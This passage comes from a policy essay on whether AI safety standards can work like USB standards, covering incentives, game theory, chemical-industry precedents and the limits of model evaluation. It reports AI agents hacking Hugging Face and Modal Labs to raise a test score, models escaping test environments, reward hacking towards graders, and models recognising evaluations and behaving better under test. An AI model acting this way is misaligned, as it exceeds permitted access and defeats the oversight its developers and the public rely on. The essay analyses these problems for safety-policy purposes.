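A bigger weakness is that the standards due in January are internal to each company. One developer might require a person to approve every test in which a model can reach the internet, while another might only record what the model did and review the log the next day. Both could have "minimum internal standards", and an auditor could truthfully report that each company follows its own, but readers couldn't conclude from those reports that the companies were equally careful. Six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards, so the Joint Commitment hasn't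 yet produced a shared one.

The six documents could still be the basis for a shared standard. If the companies compared them at their regular meetings, they could identify what all six already do and adopt that as a common minimum. This minimum would be fairly easy to agree on, but it would tend to be only as strict as the least demanding company's practice.

### No agreed limits so far

None of the five efforts has produced a shared limit standard, though several people involved have asked for restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Seventeen days later, Amodei and Musk signed the White House accord, whose four steps do not include slowing down. After the meeting, Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

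The accord's language on computer access comes closest to setting a limit. It says that companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, but it doesn't require a company to delay or withdraw a model that does. The problem has already occurred. Mascellino reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

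SAFA's benchmarks would also set a threshold for which models count as frontier models. A model that crossed it would need an evaluation, but its developer could still release it afterwards.

SAFA could also arrive at limits through its work on existing promises. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself and can revise. To spell out how to carry out that promise, SAFA's planners would have to agree on common thresholds. A developer could then no longer loosen its threshold on its own when a rival released a better model.

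## Where do AI developers' incentives differ from those of USB makers?

A company that ignores the USB specification mostly hurts itself, because it loses customers. An AI developer that ignores a safety standard may save months of work and release a better model sooner, and many of the people it puts at risk are not its customers. This difference matters a great deal for limit standards, somewhat for process standards and fairly little for test methods.

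### What compliance costs, and who suffers without it

The faulty cables of 2015 and 2016 mostly damaged their buyers' equipment. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also hacked at least one other outside company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is debatable, but if something like it happened, most of the victims would have no contract with the developer, and the developer would pay for the damage only if a court or government forced it to.

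Complying is also a greater burden for AI developers. In 1996 a PC maker could add a USB port with a 35-cent connector. A serious safety standard may delay an AI developer by weeks or months while its competitors keep improving their models. Such a delay probably also sets a developer back more than it once did. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models accounted for more than 80% of contributions to its code, and that its engineers were absorbing eight times as much new code a day as two years earlier. A developer that may not use its newest model until it passes a test will therefore be slower to build the next one.

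Developers would do some safety work without any standard, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete a customer's files is a better product. They have less incentive to do safety work that customers don't notice, such as checking whether the model could help somebody else make a pathogen.

Customers can't easily tell when a developer breaches the standard either. A company that uses an AI model can't see how the developer trained it, whether the safety team had enough time, or who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

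Amodei therefore begins his plan for slower development with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and check whether it keeps its promises. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

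The risk of acting alone is also different. A USB maker loses by departing from the standard on its own, while an AI developer that keeps to a safety standard on its own could fall behind its rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic had argued much the same in June, saying that a pause by one lab would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

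The pressure on these companies not to slow down is real enough to be worth quantifying, but they have some reason to exaggerate it, because saying "we can't slow down alone" also gives them an excuse not to try. ABC News pointed out that the leading AI startups could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to follow a costly safety standard. As in the earlier connector example, the numbers are invented profits, with Firm 1's first in each pair.

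| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **Firm 1 cuts corners** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 earns 8 by complying and 10 by cutting corners. If Firm 2 cuts corners, Firm 1 earns 2 by complying and 4 by cutting corners. Firm 1 therefore earns 2 more by cutting corners whatever Firm 2 does, and Firm 2 faces the same choice. Both firms cut corners and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the connector game, where neither firm wanted to leave the agreement once they had made it, because here both do.

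A penalty can deter cheating if it costs a cheating firm more than 2 on average. If an inspector has a 25% chance of catching the firm, the penalty has to exceed 8, because a quarter of 8 is 2. That is as much as the firm's profit when both comply, and a private standards body would struggle to collect that much from a member. If the chance of detection rises to 80%, any penalty above 2.5 is enough. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can make detection more likely even if they have no power to punish anyone.

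The example treats the decision as a single event, but the same few companies release models year after year. Suppose two firms face the decision every year, and each complies until it catches the other cheating, then cuts corners for good. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. Cheating then pays only if the firm values next year's profit at less than a third of this year's. Few companies are that impatient, so two firms could keep such an agreement without fines.

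But this depends on the victim noticing the breach quickly. If that takes two years, the cheat gains 2 in both years before it loses anything, and the threshold rises from a third to about 58%. It also depends on the cheat expecting the competition to continue. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI may be getting close to building its own successors. A developer that expects the next model to give it a permanent lead has much less to fear from a rival's retaliation in later years.

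### When one accident hurts the whole industry

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the risk of a serious accident, which might bring the firms' interests closer to the public's. An accident at one developer could lead to strict new laws, lawsuits and lost customers for all of them. Suppose this risk lowers each firm's payoff by 3 on average whenever either firm cuts corners. For example, there might be a 10% chance of an accident that lowers each firm's payoff by 30.

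| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 8, 8 | −1, 7 |
| **Firm 1 cuts corners** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

Firm 1 now does better by doing whatever Firm 2 does. It gets 8 rather than 7 by complying when Firm 2 complies, and 1 rather than −1 by cutting corners when Firm 2 cuts corners. Mutual compliance and mutual neglect are therefore both stable, and which one the firms end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

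Complying gives Firm 1 a higher expected payoff than cutting corners only if the probability *p* that Firm 2 complies is more than two-thirds. Firm 1 expects 8*p* − (1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 1, from complying, and 7*p* + (1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 1, from cutting corners. A firm that is 60% sure that its rival will comply should therefore cut corners, even though it would much rather that both complied. Proof that the rival is complying would change its decision, so verification matters more here than punishment.

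The problem gets harder as the number of firms grows. If Firm 1 had five rivals, and a single careless rival did as much harm as Firm 2 does in the table, Firm 1 would need to be about 92% sure that each one would be careful.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the shared loss exceeds the 2 that a firm gains by cheating. If the loss were only 1, a firm with a compliant rival would earn 9 by cutting corners and 8 by complying, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The second is that another careless firm adds nothing to the danger. If each careless firm cost the industry another 3, mutual neglect would leave both with −2, while complying alone would still give −1, so complying would always be better. The risk of an accident probably does rise with the number of careless developers, but one is enough to cause a sufficiently large disaster.

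The Hugging Face incident is rough evidence that AI companies share little of the loss when one of them fails. Amodei wrote that it would be easy, but a mistake, to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. He probably wouldn't have needed to urge this if the incident had already cost OpenAI's rivals a lot of money.

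### Developers outside the agreement

A company that doesn't adopt USB does little harm to the companies that do. When Apple used its own connector on the iPhone, for example, other companies' USB devices kept working. An AI developer that stays out of a safety agreement can take customers from the developers that joined, and it can also cause the kind of accident they gave up profits to avoid.

If a third developer always cuts corners in the accident example, the industry loses 3 whatever Firms 1 and 2 do. Those two firms earn 5 each if both comply and 1 each if neither does. If only one complies, it earns −1 and the other earns 7. Each firm again earns 2 more by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so one careless outsider is enough to turn the accident game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A less dangerous outsider may not have this effect. But if its carelessness alone cost the industry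 more than 1 on average, the members could prevent less than 2 of the loss by complying, and they would be better off cutting corners too.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside SAFA's first round, but Chinese companies are a bigger problem for any American agreement. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear that if the US slows down alone, it would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap.

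How much of a pause's benefit an outsider undoes depends partly on how far behind the leaders it is. If it is six months behind and doesn't slow down, the leaders lose half their lead by pausing for three months, but everyone gets three more months before the next dangerous ability arrives. After a six-month pause the leaders have no lead left, and a longer pause would change who develops the ability first without delaying it further. This is a simplification, since an outsider that learns from the leaders' models would probably slow down a little when they did.

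Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China and other authoritarian states in stages. According to ABC News, he thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one would give up little strategic advantage, and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles.

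That argument has some merit, but it makes the agreement depend on governments that trust each other even less than the companies do. The USB founders didn't need a hostile state's cooperation to make their connector useful.

### Are the incentives closer than this?

The chief executives' statements in September 2026 look like good evidence that developers now want the same thing. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes.

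The statements may well be sincere, but we can't tell from them which game the companies are in. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both firms do better if both comply (8 each) than if neither does (4 each). A chief executive who planned to race until everyone else stopped could therefore make the same statement. Such a person might naturally also ask governments to impose restraint on the whole field, as several chief executives have done.

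Costly steps that a company takes alone are better evidence. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, and the company is holding off on selling shares to the public this year while it works on safety. In September Amodei committed Anthropic alone to the embedded evaluators, but left limits on the pace of progress to an industry-wide agreement. By November he had proposed principles for a law that include speed limits on self-improving AI, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

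Amodei also argues that good behaviour has commercial rewards. He says many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has seen a similar effect, though less often, with customers and the media, and calls it a "race to the top". In the numerical example, a reward of more than 2 for complying would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 for cheating.

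I suspect few rewards are that large for the most expensive kinds of safety.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission, so the rewards of doing so evidently don't always cover the cost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with the decision, because candidates have to fit the company's culture. He also worries that a company has to stay near the front to get others to follow its example, which speeds up the race it wants to slow.

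Liability could supply some of the missing penalty. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Both agree that liability isn't enough on its own. A victim has to work out whose model was involved and prove that the company was at fault. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one.

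Insurers and large customers could also push developers to comply. An insurer might charge more to cover a developer that had skipped its audits, and a bank might refuse to buy from one. But the bank would care mainly about whether the model could leak its records, and much less about whether it could help another user make a biological weapon. The insurer would have very little data for pricing the risk of a rare catastrophe.

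That leaves shared reputation, the best reason to expect rivals to police themselves. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI companies are arguably in that position now. But Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each firm then has a reason to leave the work of self-regulation to the others.

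### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a good test of shared reputation. Its public standing fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

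In October 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Companies had to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and could meet the requirement by using less paper in the office. They graded their own progress every year. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but at first it expelled none.

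In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

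Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster than non-members. In two of the four statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants. The study is therefore much better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members' falling emissions could have concluded that Responsible Care was a success.

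The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme might also have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a later study of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership improved safety. The two results may differ because an accident can kill a company's own workers and shut down its own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes work better where a company already has a strong interest in the outcome.

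From 2005 the programme required members to get certification from an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The audits may still have had some effect, especially since serious accidents are rare, which makes a change in their number hard to detect. But a company can pass an honest audit without reducing its emissions if the code sets no target for them.

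The nuclear power industry seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite research that credits its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and a federal regulator backed it. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

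Responsible Care is most relevant to AI process standards. Like Responsible Care, the White House accord of September 2026 lists procedures but sets no penalties. The accord includes an outside auditor from the start, but the certification studies suggest that an auditor may not change much without a common target to check against.

Six AI companies can watch one another more easily than 180 chemical companies can, but outsiders would find it much harder to check on them. King and Lenox could measure the chemical programme's failure because the law required factories to report their emissions. They thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries, and outsiders have no comparable record of how carefully AI companies train and guard their models.

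### Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises?

The best record so far comes from the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

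The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. Some signatories largely don't build models, so they have few weights to protect. High scores need the same caution, because Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour or would have done the same things anyway.

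The forum members' high scores are mildly encouraging, because the AI companies that joined disclosed more than the others, whereas in the chemical industry the dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. But the forum's members are also among the largest and most closely watched AI companies, so membership may not be the reason they disclosed more.

The bigger problem is that most of these promises didn't require restraint. A company can run a bug bounty, publish a safety report and fund research while releasing every model on schedule. The scores are therefore fair evidence of how AI companies treat promises that are easy to keep, but almost no evidence of whether they would hold back a finished model while a rival released one.

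### How the three kinds of standard compare

The gain from cutting corners and the penalty needed to prevent it both differ a lot between the three kinds of standard. The gains below are again invented, and each case assumes a 25% chance of detection.

| Kind of standard | Gain from cutting corners | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Test-method | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Process | 1 | 4 |
| Limit | 6 | 24 |

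A test-method standard is the most like USB, because it costs little to follow and is more useful when rivals adopt it too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint safety testing among the forms of voluntary cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks. Developers might argue about whose test to adopt, as Intel and its rivals argued about host controllers, but each would usually prefer a shared test it dislikes to no shared test. The main exception is a developer that expects an embarrassing result, because it would gain by choosing a different test or not publishing.

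Process standards need more outside pressure, though some breaches, such as failing to hire an auditor, are easy to see. It is much harder to know whether a company showed its auditor everything or changed its plans after a bad report. Judging by evidence from the chemical industry, a process standard with no penalty and no common target would probably produce the required committees and paperwork, but its effect on the danger would be uncertain. It could still be worth having if it helps careful companies convince one another that they are being careful, because in the accident game that belief makes compliance worthwhile.

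Limit standards have all of these problems. The harm would fall largely on outsiders, the delay could be long, a company could train a forbidden model in secret, and a developer outside the agreement could release an equivalent one. A company also gives up nothing under a limit until it has a model that exceeds it. The gain from cheating then jumps, perhaps from almost nothing to the 6 in the table, just when the standard is supposed to work. Several years of perfect compliance before that point would be weak evidence that companies would comply afterwards.

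## Can a safety requirement be tested as a connector is?

A limit on AI models is only useful if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. USB laboratories can usually tell whether a product is within a limit by measuring it with an instrument. Evaluators of AI models can sometimes show convincingly that a model can do something dangerous, but they have no comparable way to show that it can't.

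### One resistor and one computer network

Some of the faulty USB-C cables of 2015 lacked a required 56-kilohm resistor. Its tolerance is 5%, so any value from 53.2 to 58.8 kilohms passes. A technician can measure it in about a minute, and a technician in another country will get nearly the same reading from the same cable a year later. Neither has to decide how much effort to put into the test.

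The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model has the dangerous ability to break into a well-defended network by itself. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in, and the institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

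| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this. If its real success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20. But Zero Energy has no equivalent of the 5% tolerance, and the results depend on several choices the institute had to make.

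### How the evaluator's choices change the result

The model version made the biggest difference. An evaluator who tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have reported that OpenAI's model couldn't break into the network.

The time allowed for each run matters almost as much. Suppose a limit standard forbade the release of any model that solves Zero Energy in at least half of its runs. If the evaluator stopped each run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would fail, because half of its runs took about 15 hours or less. GPT-6 Astra would pass, because most of its runs took more than 42 hours. With a cap of 48 hours, both models would fail. Real attackers have no cap, so whoever set one for the standard would be choosing it largely for convenience.

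Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities, for example by improving the prompts or the software that lets the model act. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The tools available to a model also affect what a test can show. On Zero Energy, the models built and repaired their own hacking tools, which they couldn't have done in a test that only asked them questions.

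The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with it. Testing without safeguards shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and testing with them shows what a customer could do. Both tests are reasonable, but a standard would have to specify which one to use, or a developer could choose whichever gave the better result.

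Evaluators also make mistakes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the simulated company had no security team watching the network. Repeating the test without the error would cost only about $2,000 for 12 runs at the median price.

A model's failure at a task is much harder to interpret than its success. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. It would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and the evaluator might well call it safe. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. This is awkward for a limit standard, because the developer is usually trying to show that its model can't do something.

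Different analyses of the same data can give different answers. METR's main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

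A range that wide can make a numerical limit nearly useless. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the private version of the same document and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. If a resistor failed because it measured 58.9 kilohms instead of 58.8, a technician could check the result with a better meter, but nobody has a more accurate way to measure the pace of AI research.

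### Tests that a developer can train for

USB-IF can safely publish its tests, because a manufacturer that designs a cable only to pass the resistor test still has to fit the right resistor, which is the purpose of the test.

Unlike a connector, an AI model can pass a published test without meeting the requirement the test is meant to check. If a standards body published 1,000 dangerous requests that a model must refuse, a developer could train its model on that list. The model might then refuse all 1,000 and still answer the same requests when they are worded slightly differently.

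A model can learn to game a safety test even if its developer doesn't intend to cheat. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on tests of whether their models are well behaved, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. The evaluation group Apollo Research found a similar problem in joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers a grader scores highly. As this stage went on, the models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

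One option is to publish the method but withhold the questions, as MLCommons does with most of its prompts. Developers can then see what the test covers, how it is scored and what a typical question looks like. Most school exams work this way, and it would probably be good enough for many test-method standards.

Keeping the test questions secret also causes problems. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can record every question, so the standards body needs a steady supply of new ones. A developer that fails can't check the questions for faults itself and would need someone independent to do it. New questions also make it harder to repeat a test exactly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

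### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced the exhaust fumes until it was over. The company's engineers wrote that software deliberately, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

An AI model can behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. It may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a company that doesn't exist, and change its response. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI showed models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

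A test result can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves perfectly when it recognises a test, but otherwise behaves badly in 10% of the tasks that give it the chance. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1%, and the model will pass if the limit is 2%.

More realistic tests help, and so does watching the model in ordinary use, the equivalent of testing cars on the road. Evaluators can also check the model's written reasoning for suggestions that the task may be a test. But Apollo's current project at OpenAI includes finding out whether reasoning about undermining oversight would be detectable. A standard that relied on reading a model's reasoning would depend on the answer, which is not yet known.

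### Certificates for models that keep changing

USB-IF lets a manufacturer sell an updated webcam without retesting it if it does not differ significantly from the old one. It is much harder to say what counts as a significant difference between versions of an AI model.

The AI Security Institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, according to Constantin, a few days before OpenAI launched it. A developer can prove that it released exactly the model it tested by publishing a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file does. But the safeguards, standing instructions and tools around a model can change while its file stays the same. A model that was fairly harmless in a chat window might be less so once the developer connects it to customers' email and bank accounts.

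Developers also sell variants of their models. On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for finding security flaws (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). It would be strange for a certificate on hacking risk issued for GPT-6 Astra to cover GPT-6 Cyber too.

An AI model can do harm before there is a finished product to certify, while its developer is still training it or using it only internally. A prototype USB cable, by contrast, can't leave the factory and damage somebody else's laptop. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

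The natural response is to keep testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of particular models. Each company provided its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models. Repeated assessment fits the problem better than a one-off certificate, but it requires far more cooperation from the company.

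### Tests too dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs difficult questions and an answer key. Publishing both would give away part of the help that the test is supposed to detect. This conflicts with the USB approach, in which any company can download the specification and check its own product against it.

Evaluators' results can be dangerous too. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce privately warns a developer before publishing a serious security flaw that somebody could soon exploit and that the developer can fix. Such flaws include universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Warning the developer first is common in computer security and seems right here, even though the public learns of the flaw later.

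A standard can require full disclosure of the test conditions. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators already covers most of them. A reader could learn, without seeing any of the biology, that an evaluator gave a model 40 hours and internet access with no safeguards in place.

But the reader then has to trust the evaluator, so evaluators arguably need standards too. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. AEF-1 is modest compared with a USB specification, but different evaluators can all follow it without revealing anything hazardous.

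### Assessors inside the companies

Placing assessors inside a company deals with several of these problems, because the assessors can see secret tests, unfinished models and records of ordinary use. The main question is how much they may tell people outside the company.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

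OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. The details below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms for publishing |
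|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk, including how far AI is speeding up research | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not spelled out by Mowshowitz |
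| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can also delay some findings, because its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's own tests are poor, since nobody could use that finding in an attack.

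Assessors have narrower access at OpenAI than Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

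OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That's a fair point, and a shared standard could help by setting a minimum level of access that every developer has to give evaluators.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling term. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will hear nothing from Transluce about the models that matter most. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results, which is some protection, but its members would have to disclose the same secrets to tell the public what OpenAI's rivals or customers might need to know.

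METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

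Anthropic's reason for the redactions is defensible, but it exposes a difficulty for any shared standard. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mostly from what they publish, and that current reports leave out the details a rival would need to copy a method. Some of those details would also help the rival build a stronger model. USB's founders never faced this choice, because telling competitors exactly how to build a port made the founders' own products more useful.

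METR could at least say that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. That right is worth including in any standard, because it reveals none of the company's secrets and keeps readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one.

### Years between USB versions, months between models

The major versions of USB appeared in 1996, 2000, 2008 and 2019. The Promoters published smaller revisions in between, but manufacturers generally had years to design products around each major version.

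AI models change much faster. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. So in a little over four months, OpenAI went from a model that failed every run on Zero Energy, a network that the AI Security Institute had taken five months to build, to one that solved them all. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

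An old USB test remains useful because new devices still have to do what it checks, but an AI test stops being useful for comparing models once they all get the same result. Formal approval would worsen this problem by adding delay. The IEC published its edition of the Type-C specification about 16 months after the Promoters released the text, and an AI test that waited that long would be several model generations out of date.

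It would make sense to put the rules for reporting a test and the tests in separate documents, because they change at different speeds. The reporting rules could last for years, since evaluators will always need to state the model, the budget and the safeguards. A technical group could replace the tests every few months, but then results from different years would be hard to compare, and whoever chose the next test would have considerable influence over which models passed.

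### Which requirements can an assessor check today?

| Requirement | Can an assessor check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish the conditions of every test | Yes, by reading the report |
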